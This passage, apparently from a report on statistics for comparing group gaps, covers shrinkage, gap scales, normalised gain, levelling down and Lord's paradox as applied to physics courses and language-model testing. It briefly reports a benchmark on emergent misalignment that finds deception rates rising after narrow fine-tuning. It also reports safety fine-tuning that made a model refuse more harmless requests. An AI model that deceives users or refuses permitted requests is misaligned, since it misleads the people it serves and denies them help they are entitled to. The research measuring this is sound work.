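Even with equal samples, shrinkage understates real changes. The additive part of the guide's model has a single posttest term, so it predicts the same gain for every group, and only the stratum effects can capture differences in gains. In a stratum with 12 people at each test, a real fall of 10 points relative to other groups would appear on average as a fall of 4.3 points. The method is therefore biased towards finding that a course preserved the debts. Researchers can reduce this bias by adding terms that allow, for example, all Black students' gains to differ from other students' gains. The model can estimate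 such a term from many strata together, then shrink each stratum's gain towards a more realistic value.

Another remedy is to have the model assume or estimate a correlation between a group's two stratum effects. The guide's model estimates them independently, although a group that scores below its additive prediction before a course will probably do so afterwards too. With a correlation in the model, the larger sample helps to estimate the stratum's effect in the smaller one. If the correlation is 0.8 and the chance errors are unrelated, the stratum with 120 students before and 12 after would have estimated deviations of 9.0 and 7.8 points, which reduces the false change from 4.5 points to 1.2.

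The same correlation makes real changes harder to see. The weight that the model gives to an observed change is

variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of the chance error in the change).

With independent effects, the variance of true changes is 25 + 25 = 50. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10. With 12 people at each test, the chance error has a variance of 67, so the weight is 10/77 = 0.13, and a real fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of 1.3. Larger samples help with both problems. Testing the same students twice also helps, because part of the chance error is then common to both tests and cancels out.

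A longitudinal version of MAIHDA, which Bell and others published in 2024 and applied to mental health in the UK, can model this. Leckie and colleagues describe it as fitting a separate average trajectory for each stratum. With two tests, a trajectory is a starting level and a gain, and a multilevel model can estimate how these are related. Leckie and colleagues see no reason why the advantages of shrinkage would not carry over to trajectories, but they say future studies should confirm this.

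### Nineteen Asian subgroups

Le and colleagues used MAIHDA to find out how much students within the single category "Asian" differ. Their data cover 16,810 students in 493 introductory physics courses at 64 American institutions. Until spring 2022, LASSO recorded Asian students as one group. After that, students could choose more specific identities, such as Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese, and combine them with others. Nineteen of the resulting subgroups had at least ten students. The researchers numbered the subgroups instead of naming them, so that nobody would use the results as a ranking.

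| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Single Asian group | 43.2 | 57.6 |
| Lowest subgroup | 35.1 | 49.5 |
| Highest subgroup | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Spread between subgroups | 15.8 points | 15.4 points |

The single Asian group gained 14.4 points from the course. The highest and lowest subgroups differed by more than this at both tests, and the lowest finished slightly below where the highest had started. Their 95% intervals did not overlap at either test, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A typical subgroup was about 4 points from the single group's average, equivalent to four to five weeks of learning in a 16-week course.

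The single group is a different set of students from the nineteen subgroups combined. It includes only those who took the courses before LASSO changed its questions, so some of the 4 points may reflect differences between years or colleges. The spread doesn't have this problem, because it compares subgroups from the same period. The model also omits gender and first-generation status, and the share of first-generation students was 6% in one subgroup and 83% in another.

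These results are good evidence that the category hides large differences, but weaker evidence that the courses preserved those differences, which is how Le and colleagues interpret the nearly constant spread. Their model also has one posttest term for all students, so it starts from equal gains, and subgroups of 11 to 20 students have too few scores to move the estimates far from that. The predicted gains vary from 9.9 to 15.0 points, and the two smallest gains are in subgroups of 134 and 259 students. But the 95% interval for every stratum effect includes zero, so the data don't clearly show which subgroups gained less.

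Variance shares are also easy to misread when each group has two strata. In the model without predictors, 4.2% of the variance in scores lay between strata. Adding predictors for when students took the test, which of two tests they took and whether they were repeating the course cut this between-strata variance by 58%. Adding race brought the total reduction to 82%. That 82% includes the effect of a semester's teaching, so it is not the share explained by adding up racial identities.

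### What a stratum effect means

A stratum effect shows whether a group scores above or below its additive prediction, so a group can have a positive effect and still score low. In the simulation, first-generation Black women scored higher than the sum of their attributes predicted, so their stratum effect should be positive, but their true score was 32, which was 17 points lower than that of continuing-generation White men.

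Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) based their main criticism in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* on this point, warning that stratum effects do not meaningfully measure advantage unless researchers combine them with the main effects. They also objected to the main effects, which in their simulations described an artificial population where all strata are the same size.

Numbers from one of those simulations illustrate their second objection. An attribute adds 1 point to a person's score, or 2 points if the person also has a second attribute, and 70% of people have the second one. The first attribute therefore adds an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 points across people, but 1.5 points across equally weighted strata. The additive prediction and every stratum effect depend on which average the model uses.

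Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, agreed that nobody should judge advantage from stratum effects alone. On the second point, they replied that MAIHDA weights strata by how precisely the data measure them, which usually gives a result between the two averages. They said the simulations matched the equal-weight average because they put 100,000 people into 32 strata and made the differences between strata unrealistically large. They also defended the weighting on principle, arguing that an average over people mostly describes the majority, which intersectional research exists partly to correct.

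To see whether the choice matters in practice, they reanalysed a study of body mass index in 32,788 Americans, divided into 384 possible strata. They forced the main effects to match those from an ordinary regression that weights people equally. The new stratum effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, compared with 0.87 in the simulated data. The objection is correct in theory, but it would not have changed the conclusions of the body mass index study.

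Nasir Bashir argued in 2026 that shrinkage implicitly reweights the strata towards equal sizes, so the results describe a hypothetical population. He also argued that differences between strata can have explanations other than those intersectionality offers, and that MAIHDA is best seen as a descriptive tool. A descriptive tool is enough to measure whether a gap has changed, provided that nobody treats a stratum effect as proof of its cause.

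### Can shrinkage hide real interactions?

Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards what the separate attributes predict, which reduces the deviations that an intersectional analysis looks for. The pull is strongest in the smallest groups, which often face several disadvantages at once. Leckie and colleagues, who recommend the method, acknowledge that its estimates are "biased towards additivity".

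The problem also comes up in applied work. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities*, which followed young adults in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic, merged some of the rarer ethnic and sexual identities. Some combinations still had few people or none, and according to the paper, this probably limited its ability to detect intersectional effects.

The case for accepting the bias is that separate averages are usually less accurate. With 12 people per stratum and the same variances as before, a separate average has a mean squared error of 400/12 ≈ 33, compared with about 14 for the shrunken estimate, averaged over all strata. Shrinkage also reduces false positives. Leckie and colleagues cite a simulation by Bell, Holman and Jones in which the additive model produced fewer of them than separate averages did.

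But the shrunken estimates are less accurate for unusual groups. For a stratum 10 points away from its additive prediction, the shrunken estimate has a mean squared error of 39 (a variance of 6 plus a squared bias of 33), so the separate average is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate at a deviation of about 9 points. If these deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 7% of strata deviate by more than that. MAIHDA is the better choice for the other 93%, but it does worse on the strata with the largest interactions, which an intersectional analysis most needs to find.

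Leckie and colleagues' own case for the method rests on formulas that assume the additive model is true and stratum effects are bell-shaped. They consider this realistic because main effects usually explain 60–95% of the differences between strata. The physics simulation is a useful check because its true scores came from real groups, and MAIHDA still performed better almost everywhere. But main effects explained about 80% of the differences in that simulation, so it doesn't show how well MAIHDA performs when interactions dominate.

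Researchers can add a particular interaction, such as one between race and gender, to the main effects when they have good reason to expect it and enough data to estimate it. The model then shrinks each group's estimate towards a prediction that includes the interaction. Leckie and colleagues expect the gain in accuracy to be small in most applications and accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about overall accuracy may prefer separate averages. Publishing each group's observed average and size next to its shrunken estimate would let readers see how much of the estimate comes from the group's own scores.

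## What counts as a narrower gap

Even when every stratum's error rate is known exactly, whether a gap has narrowed or widened can depend on how the rates are compared. Suppose safety fine-tuning cuts errors from 10% to 4% in the reference group and from 30% to 16% in another group. The difference between their error rates falls from 20 to 12 percentage points, but the second group's error rate goes from three times the reference group's to four times.

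| Scale | Before | After | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (other group's rate − reference group's rate) | 20 points | 12 points | narrows |
| Ratio (other group's rate ÷ reference group's rate) | 3.0 | 4.0 | widens |
| Odds ratio (other group's odds ÷ reference group's odds) | 3.9 | 4.6 | widens |

The odds of an error are the share of requests with an error divided by the share without one. Before training, the odds are 30/70 in the other group and 10/90 in the reference group, a ratio of 3.9.

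### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

The difference is the number of extra errors per 100 requests in the other group. It suits someone who wants to know how much harm the gap does. In the example, it falls from 20 to 12.

The ratio describes how unevenly the remaining errors are shared. If both groups send the same number of requests, the other group gets 75% of all errors before training and 80% after. This matters to someone who suspects that the training mainly fixed the reference group's problems. But whether the gap seems to narrow or widen can depend on whether the ratio compares errors or correct answers. The other group's rate of correct answers rises from 78% of the reference group's rate to 88%, which looks like a narrowing gap.

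The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping errors for correct answers only inverts the ratio. It is also the natural scale for logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes. But people misread an odds ratio of 4.6 as meaning that errors are 4.6 times as likely, when in this example they are four times as likely.

For intersecting groups, the scale also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose the error rate is 10% for people with neither of two attributes and 20% for people with only one of them. For people with both, the rate would be 30% if the effects add in percentage points, 36% if the odds multiply, and 40% if the rates multiply. If their true rate is 36%, they do worse than predicted on the first scale, as predicted on the second, and better than predicted on the third.

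The same four error rates could show that the gap shrank by 40% or grew by a third, depending on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Testers who choose the scale after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the conclusion they prefer, so they should commit to a scale beforehand and publish all four rates. The difference is usually the better main scale when each error harms someone. A ratio is more informative when errors are rare but serious, although chance errors can change it greatly when the baseline rate is low.

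### Scaling by the room left for change

A group that starts with few errors can't improve by many points. Some researchers therefore divide a change by the largest change that was possible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, do this in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. This is the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated requests. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. For each kind, they calculated

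scaled change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The denominator is the headroom, the share of responses that could still turn bad. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every response is now bad.

Domingues and colleagues scale the changes because some behaviours start at much higher rates than others and have less room to rise. Deception rates, for example, were already between 46% and 70% before the fine-tuning. But scaling can make a modest rise look large. The model Gemma 4 31B had a scaled change of 0.425 for deception, which would be a rise of 23 points from a starting rate of 46%, but only 13 points from 70%. The researchers caution readers about this and also publish the unscaled differences.

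Their formula is for harm that increases. When errors fall, the room for change is the error rate itself, because it can't go below zero:

share of errors removed = (rate before − rate after) / rate before.

In the example at the start of this section, training removes 60% of the reference group's errors (6 points out of 10) but only 47% of the other group's (14 out of 30), so the ratio between the groups' errors rises. Dividing by EMERGE's headroom instead would give improvements of 7% (6/90) and 20% (14/70), and the other group would appear to have improved three times as much.

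### The dispute over normalised gain

Physics education researchers have argued about the same calculation since 1998, when Richard Hake used it to compare courses. His measure, normalised gain, is

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake gives the example of a class that goes from 44% to 63%. It gained 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalised gain is 0.34, which is also the share of wrong answers that the course removed. Comparing two groups' normalised gains therefore always agrees with comparing the ratio of their error rates before and after on whether the gap narrowed, even when the difference in points has changed in the opposite direction.

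Hake wanted a measure fair to classes with different starting scores. In his survey, a class's starting average was correlated with its plain gain but not with its normalised gain. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, analysed data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They found, however, that classes that started higher tended to have higher normalised gains, with a correlation of 0.43. For Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation was only −0.11.

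Nissen and colleagues then compared men and women in 43 courses, and men started ahead in 41 of them. Men gained more than women in 33 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d. They conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with higher starting scores. In their data, the plain gain had a correlation of only 0.11 with the starting score, so most of normalised gain's correlation with the starting score seems to come from dividing by the room left to improve.

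A correlation is not necessarily a bias, however, because students who start ahead may really master a larger share of what they don't yet know. Coletta and Steinert (2020) defend the measure in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, as do Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, which connects it with estimates of learning rates. In a simple model where a course gives students the same chance of mastering each thing they don't know, normalised gain estimates that chance. But if learning adds about the same number of points wherever students start, normalised gain makes the group that started ahead look as if it learned more.

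Researchers also disagree about whether normalised gains can be meaningfully averaged. Burkholder and others argue that the gains follow a distribution with no definable mean, which would make averages meaningless. Coletta (2023) disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*. In *Beyond Normalized Gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) propose reporting results in a way that shows how students with different levels of preparation did. That seems the most useful suggestion for testing a language model. A tester could compare groups separately on easy and hard requests instead of relying on one scaled number.

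### Subgroups in Singapore

A fine-tuning experiment with intersecting groups shows how much these choices matter. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They formed 98 subgroups of at least 30 people each, defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They asked a model to answer as a typical member of a subgroup, such as a Chinese Buddhist, and counted an answer as correct if it matched that subgroup's most common answer.

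The researchers fine-tuned seven small open models on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which combined attributes in ways absent from the fine-tuning data. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 62%, and the average error fell from about 27% of the answer scale to 17%. On a scale from 1 to 10, answering 5 instead of 6 is an error of one ninth of the scale.

This fine-tuning trained the models in values rather than safety, and it removed some refusals. One model, Llama 3.2 3B, refused 4.9% of the test questions beforehand, mostly those on sensitive subjects such as abortion, and none afterwards. The results therefore don't predict how safety fine-tuning would affect the same subgroups.

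Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups as

relative gap = (highest value − lowest value) / highest value.

The relative gap in accuracy shrank from 0.240 to 0.179, but the relative gap in error size grew from 0.280 to about 0.336. The researchers conclude that accuracy can hide a growing inequality because it counts a near miss and a wild guess as equally wrong. They also conclude that training may have reduced error size most for subgroups that already had an advantage.

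The first part of that conclusion is reasonable as a general warning, but the relative scale explains much of the contrast. Tan and colleagues also published the results for each subgroup, averaged over the seven models. Recalculating the gaps from those averages, both as plain differences and as relative gaps, gives:

| Subgroups formed by | Accuracy: difference (points) | Accuracy: relative gap | Error size: difference (% of scale) | Error size: relative gap |
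|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and ethnicity | 10.8 → 12.5 | 22% → 18% | 8.1 → 7.0 | 26% → 33% |
| Ethnicity and religion | 6.1 → 4.9 | 12% → 7% | 4.3 → 3.4 | 15% → 19% |
| Age and religion | 10.3 → 12.6 | 20% → 18% | 10.7 → 7.8 | 34% → 37% |

The relative gaps move in the directions that Tan and colleagues report. Measured as plain differences, however, the gap in error size narrows in all three sets of subgroups, and the gap in accuracy widens in two of them. The two methods give different results because training raised accuracy and reduced errors for everyone. Dividing by a higher accuracy makes the gap look smaller, while dividing by a smaller error makes it look larger.

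Malays aged 55 to 64 and Chinese people aged 16 to 24 were near opposite ends of the range. The average error fell from 31.3% of the scale to 21.5% for the older Malays and from 23.2% to 15.5% for the young Chinese people. The gap between them narrowed from 8.1 percentage points to 6.0, but the ratio of the older Malays' error to the young Chinese people's rose from 1.35 to 1.39. Describing this only as a widening gap would be misleading.

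### Better than the alternative, or equal?

A scale determines how to measure a gap but not whether closing it is the goal. In *Equity in College Physics Student Learning*, Van Dusen and Nissen (2020) judged the same courses by two definitions of equity and got opposite answers. They had data on 13,857 students in 187 introductory physics courses, of which 34 used lectures and 153 used collaborative learning. They could not compare the two teaching methods in their later study of three sciences because nearly every course in it was collaborative.

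One definition, "equity of individuality", requires a teaching method to produce better results for marginalised groups than the alternative does. The other, "equality of learning", requires all groups to learn the same amount. Both differ from equal final scores, the standard these researchers used in their work on educational debts.

| Predicted gain (points) | Lectures | Collaborative learning |
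|---|---|---|
| White men | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Black men | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Difference | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The model predicts 3.06 points more learning in collaborative courses for every group, so these courses pass the test of being better than the alternative but not the test of equal learning. Every other group still gains less than White men, with gaps ranging from 2.2 points for White women to 7.4 for Black men.

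The mixed result follows from the form of the model, which has one term for lectures and none that would let their effect differ between groups. Adding the same 3.06 points to every group's gain leaves the differences between groups unchanged. Van Dusen and Nissen left out the extra terms because they didn't improve the model's fit, but only 64 Black students and 15 Pacific Islanders took lecture courses. They acknowledge they can't be certain that all groups benefit equally. Even the overall benefit has a standard error of 1.61 points, so chance could explain it.

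Whether the gap narrows also depends on the scale. Black men's predicted gain is 57% of White men's in lecture courses and 64% in collaborative ones, so collaborative teaching brought learning closer to equal on a ratio scale.

These predictions also compare students who start their course with the same score, but Black men started about 11.5 points behind White men. The model predicts about a third of a point more gain for each point lower a student starts, so Black men's debt would grow by about 3.6 points during a course, roughly half the 7.4-point difference between equally prepared students.

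Van Dusen and Nissen point out weaknesses in both definitions. Equal learning preserves any gap students start with and treats White men as the standard for everyone else. A method can be better than the alternative for marginalised groups and still widen the gap if the reference group benefits more.

### When the better-served group gets worse

A gap can also close because results get worse for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and are mainly concerned with losses that don't help the worse-served group. In the invented cases below, the two groups start with error rates of 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. The last column uses a lenient version of equal learning, which Nissen, Talbot and colleagues also used, in which the group that starts behind must improve at least as much as the group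 that starts ahead.

| Case | Reference group | Other group | Gap after | Does every group improve? | Does the other group improve at least as much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress | 10% → 4% | 30% → 16% | 12 points | yes | yes |
| Lopsided progress | 10% → 2% | 30% → 26% | 24 points | yes | no |
| One group loses | 10% → 20% | 30% → 30% | 10 points | no | yes |
| Everyone loses | 10% → 25% | 30% → 40% | 15 points | no | yes |
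| One gains, one loses | 10% → 14% | 30% → 22% | 8 points | no | yes |

Requiring every group to improve rules out levelling down, which the lenient test of equal learning allows. The three cases with losses would fail a strict test of equal learning because the changes are unequal, but so would the shared progress in the first row. A model that became 5 points worse for both groups would pass the strict test. Van Dusen and Nissen's own wording, "better than the alternative", covers only marginalised groups, so the last row would satisfy it, even though one group gains and the reference group loses.

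Measuring the gap as a ratio or an odds ratio doesn't help. If the reference group's error rate rises from 10% to 20% while the other group's stays at 30%, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and the odds ratio from 3.9 to 1.7. A score that combines performance with the gap can also fail. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of assistants that work with images, warns that uniformly poor performance can look fair, and divides overall performance by 1 plus the gap. With groups of equal size, average accuracy in this example falls from 80% to 75% and the gap from 0.20 to 0.10. The combined score rises from 0.80/1.20 = 0.67 to 0.75/1.10 = 0.68, although neither group's accuracy has improved.

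Levelling down happens in real systems. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to reduce racial and gender imbalances in who sees its housing advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's correction applied to one advertisement in each pair. They measured the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the mix of eligible users. For race, this share was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it.

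But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average. The researchers also examined six paired runs of an advertisement for a hair product, which they expected Meta's system to show mostly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, both groups compared saw the advertisement less after the correction. The pairs ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected individual results. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, so balance did not require the loss of reach.

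Developers can narrow a gap by making results worse for one group without intending to. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that many fairness methods look for equal rates with the smallest loss of overall accuracy. Changing the predictions the system is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. Changing them in both directions, to help one group and hurt the other, reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the smallest gap can get the same result.

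There is a serious case for counting levelling down as progress. Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so a world with less inequality is better in at least one respect, even if nobody benefits. Equality can also have good effects, such as less stigma. And some advantages harm those who lack them. If job applicants use an assistant that writes better applications for one group, the other applicants are at a disadvantage, and making the assistant equally mediocre for everyone would help them compete.

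The case against narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group is clearest in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers first improve detection for Black patients as far as they can without causing too many false alarms. They could then close the remaining gap by making the system miss more cancers in white patients, but this would help no Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that developers who did this would show too little concern for the people affected and would waste an opportunity to fix the causes of the gap. Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare, so they can reject this step and still value equality.

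The objection to levelling down is stronger for most of the errors in this report. A needless refusal or a wrong answer is usually bad for the person who gets it, whatever happens to anyone else. The multilingual experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues came close to a real example. Before safety fine-tuning, the Olmo model refused harmless requests more often in English than it did on average across 60 languages. Training raised that average far above the English rate. If it had raised the average only to the English rate, the gap would have closed without English speakers getting better answers. The fall in harmful answers might still have justified the extra refusals, but on grounds of safety rather than equality.

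A closed gap should therefore count as progress only if the worse-served group gains something, either fewer errors or a benefit that the tester can name. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead suggest a minimum level of performance for every group. If the limit were an error rate of 15%, raising the reference group's error rate from 10% to 20% would leave two groups over the limit instead of one. In the example of shared progress, only the other group, at 16%, would still be over the limit, and the developer would have to reduce that group's errors further to meet the target.

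## When a changed score is not a changed performance

The previous section mostly treated error rates as exact. In practice, they are estimated from a limited number of test items, so they can change between tests even when the model's performance stays the same.

### The worst group usually recovers

Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% in each of fifty strata, and a tester gives it 100 items per stratum. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. On average, the highest of the fifty observed rates will be about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, or about 29%. If the tester then gives the same model 100 new items per stratum, the expected rate for that worst stratum is 20%, so a gap of about 9 points will seem to have closed although the model has not changed.

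If a tester singles out a group because its first score was extreme, its second score tends to be closer to the average even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. If the developers fine-tuned the model between the two tests, they would probably attribute the change to the fine-tuning.

Real strata differ, so only part of an extreme score is luck. The share of the deviation that should persist on new items equals the weight that shrinkage would give to the stratum's own scores, so shrinkage makes the same correction before the second test. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, real differences and chance contribute equally to the variance, and half of the deviation should persist. The worst of fifty strata would score about 33% at first and about 26% on new items. With 1,000 items per stratum, the fall would be less than 1 point.

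Reusing the same items helps to the extent that the model repeats its errors. Suppose that at the second test it gets wrong 60% of the items it got wrong before and 10% of those it got right. Its overall error rate is still 20%, but the stratum that showed 29% will now show

0.29 × 60% + 0.71 × 10% = 24.5%,

so reuse has halved the false improvement. If the model gave exactly the same answers, the rate would stay at 29% and the false improvement would disappear. The 9-point gap itself would still be false at both tests, because it comes from a sample of items that happened to be hard for the model. Reuse also carries a risk. If the items or close copies of them get into the training data, the second score partly measures memory.

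A tester can avoid the problem by using one set of items to pick the worst strata and another to measure their baselines. In the example with no true differences, the chosen stratum's baseline would then be about 20%, so selection alone would not make its score appear to fall later.

### Lord's paradox

Two reasonable ways of comparing how groups change can give conflicting answers. Lord (1967), in *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*, imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effects of its dining-hall food. Neither the girls' average weight nor the boys' changes. One statistician compares the average changes and finds no sign that the food affects the sexes differently. Another compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September and finds that the boys gained substantially more. Lord considered both conclusions "visibly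 correct".

The same thing can happen with test scores. In both groups in this invented course, each extra point on the first test goes with an extra half point on the final test.

| | Reference group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Average after | 70 | 52 | 18 |
| Average gain | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Average final score of students who start at 50 | 65 | 57 | 8 |

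The other group gained 2 points more, so the gap narrowed. But among students who started at 50, those in the reference group finished 8 points ahead.

Comparing average gains shows whether the gap between groups has narrowed, which is the evidence needed to judge whether a course reduced an educational debt. Comparing students with equal first scores shows whether group membership still predicts their later scores. A teacher who suspects that a course serves equally prepared students unequally would want the second comparison.

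Pearl (2016), in *Lord’s Paradox Revisited*, explains the conflict with a causal diagram in which a person's group affects the first score, and both affect the final score. When the effects are linear,

difference in gains = b − a × (1 − c).

Here a is the starting gap, c is the effect of one extra point at the start on the final score, and b is the group's direct effect, which does not pass through the first score. In the example, 8 − 20 × (1 − 0.5) = −2. If only the first score mattered, the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 10, but the direct effect added 8 points back. Pearl concludes that both statisticians were right, because one estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain and the other its direct effect.

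Confusing these effects can make a course look better than it was. Van Dusen and Nissen cite three physics studies in which differences from before the course explained the gap in knowledge afterwards between majority and marginalised students, so the direct effect was close to zero. A large gap can remain after such a course, even though equally prepared students got equal results.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reject the idea that the two analyses simply answer different questions. They argue that someone asking what caused a change wants to explain the part that neither the starting value nor random variation accounts for. Both analyses can estimate this under certain assumptions, but when those assumptions fail, their errors typically go in opposite directions. They simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6.0 kg. Comparing changes gave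 an estimate of 0.0 kg. Comparing June weights at equal September weights gave the correct 6.0 kg when the September weights were exact, but 7.8 kg when they contained random error. Averaging two September weighings reduced that estimate to 7.0 kg.

This overestimate is regression to the mean again. In the invented course, suppose that half of the variation in first scores within each group is luck, and that everyone in a group learns the same amount. Students in the other group who score 50 have been lucky on average, since their group's average is 40. Their average true level is 45, and they finish at 45 + 12 = 57. Students in the reference group who score 50 have been unlucky on average. Their average true level is 55, and they finish at 55 + 10 = 65. Noise in the first test would then explain the whole 8-point disadvantage.

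Lord (1967) doubted both analyses, writing that no method can reliably correct for initial differences between groups using the data such studies usually have. *Statistical Adjustments When Comparing Preexisting Groups* (Lord, 1968) illustrates why analysis of covariance, the usual way to compare groups at equal baselines, usually does not adjust correctly for these differences.

For a language model, subtracting one gap from the other soundly describes what happened, apart from chance errors, but doesn't explain why. A claim that safety fine-tuning helps one group more than another on equally difficult requests requires a comparison at equal baselines, and enough items to make those baselines reliable. Even that comparison would not identify the cause if there was only one training run. Tennant and colleagues make a similar point about Lord's university: if boys eat in one hall and girls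 in another, the effect of sex can't be separated from the effect of the diet.

### Floors and ceilings

A test can't show much difference between groups if its items are far too hard or far too easy for all of them. Suppose that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)),

which rises along an S-shaped curve as skill increases. A model's skill on one group's requests is always 1 unit higher than on another's, and each stage of training adds 4 units to both.

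| | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% correct | 0.7% correct | 1 point |
| After one stage of training | 50% correct | 27% correct | 23 points |
| After two stages of training | 98% correct | 95% correct | 3 points |

Training seems to create a large gap and then almost close it, although the difference in skill never changes. The near-zero scores at the start are a floor effect and the near-perfect scores at the end are a ceiling effect.

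The odds ratio is 2.7 in every row, so switching to that scale would solve the problem if the rates were exact. But with 100 items per group, the base model would get about two right for one group and one or none for the other, which is too few to estimate a ratio. A tester needs items that are easier for the base model, or many more items. The problem also affects a dialect study discussed in a later section, which has low baselines.

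Error rates that start close to zero cause the same problem. In the multilingual experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, the Olmo model answered only 1.3% of harmful English requests before safety fine-tuning, so any sizeable improvement in other languages would narrow the gap in percentage points. Harder English requests, such as deliberate attempts to get around the model's training, might have shown an improvement in English too.

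Students who know nothing still score above zero on average on a multiple-choice test, because some of their guesses are right. *Measurement invariance across race and gender for the Force Concept Inventory* (Morley, Nissen and Van Dusen, 2023) discusses this for the 30-question mechanics test that many of the physics studies use. On seven of fourteen questions about Newton's first and second laws, students who know very little have at least a 20% chance of answering correctly. If a group averages 40% on such questions, about half of its correct answers are probably guesses, which can hide small differences in knowledge.

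Morley and colleagues found tentative signs that their statistical model of the test fits consistently only when a group averages more than about 35%. Before the course, six of their ten groups averaged below that level, including Black women at 25.4% and Hispanic women at 25.0%, while White men averaged 45.8%. After the course, all ten groups averaged above 40%. The baseline is therefore least reliable for the groups with the largest educational debts.

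### The same test for every group

Comparing groups' scores also assumes measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way for every group. For a single question, this requires that

P(correct answer | skill, group) = P(correct answer | skill).

Once a person's skill is known, their group should not help predict whether they answer correctly. But researchers cannot observe skill directly, so they have to infer it from the answers to the same test.

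Morley and colleagues used a model in which a student answers a question correctly when

loading × skill + individual variation > threshold.

A question's loading is how strongly it depends on the skill, and its threshold is how hard it is. The researchers then checked three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance requires the same questions to measure the same skills in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal thresholds. Without equal thresholds, a question could be harder for one group than for equally skilled members of another, so a difference in average scores would not necessarily reflect a difference in skill.

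The data came from 327 physics courses at 47 institutions. The ten groups combined gender with five racial and ethnic categories, and the model divided the test into five skills, such as Newton's third law and identifying forces. At each step, the researchers forced another part of the model to be equal for all groups, and the model still fitted the data. On the final test, one standard index of fit, where values above 0.95 count as good, went from 0.979 to 0.980 and then 0.977. Morley and colleagues conclude that differences in scores on the Force Concept Inventory represent real differences in knowledge.

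This is useful evidence, but the index describes the whole test and all ten groups together. About 70% of the students were White, so a problem with a few questions in one of the smaller groups might hardly change the index.

### Unfair questions or real differences?

Studies of individual questions are less reassuring. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. An analysis of 4,848 students' final tests on the LASSO platform labelled 22 of the 30 questions in the Force Concept Inventory as biased towards one group or another.

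Researchers disagree about how much biased questions contribute to gender gaps in physics test scores. The review *Gender gap on concept inventories in physics* (2013) describes a study that found seven questions favouring men and seven favouring women, and concludes that the biases cancel out. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) points out that men make up at least three quarters of the students in many of the courses studied, so questions that work badly for women could go unnoticed. In its main sample, removing the questions it identified as unfair halved the gender gap.

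*Is the Force Concept Inventory biased* also reports large DIF on many questions, across the ten groups of race and gender, but concludes that the questions are probably not biased. The pattern of DIF followed the five skills, as it would if the groups had learned different parts of mechanics to different degrees. If two students have the same total score, but one knows more about Newton's third law and the other knows more about the first law, they will have different chances of answering a question about the third law correctly, even though the question is fair to both.

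The answers alone can't show whether a score gap reflects ability or biased questions. Suppose two groups take a ten-question test and do equally well on the first five questions, but one group scores 10 points lower on the last five. To measure ability, an analyst has to assume that some of the questions, called anchors, work the same way for everyone. If the first five are the anchors, the groups have equal ability and the last five look biased against the lower-scoring group. If the last five are the anchors, that group has less ability and the first five look biased in its favour. Both analyses fit the same answers. *Effects of Anchor Item Choices on Bias on the Force Concept Inventory*, a conference talk, calls the choice of anchors crucial for any analysis of this kind.

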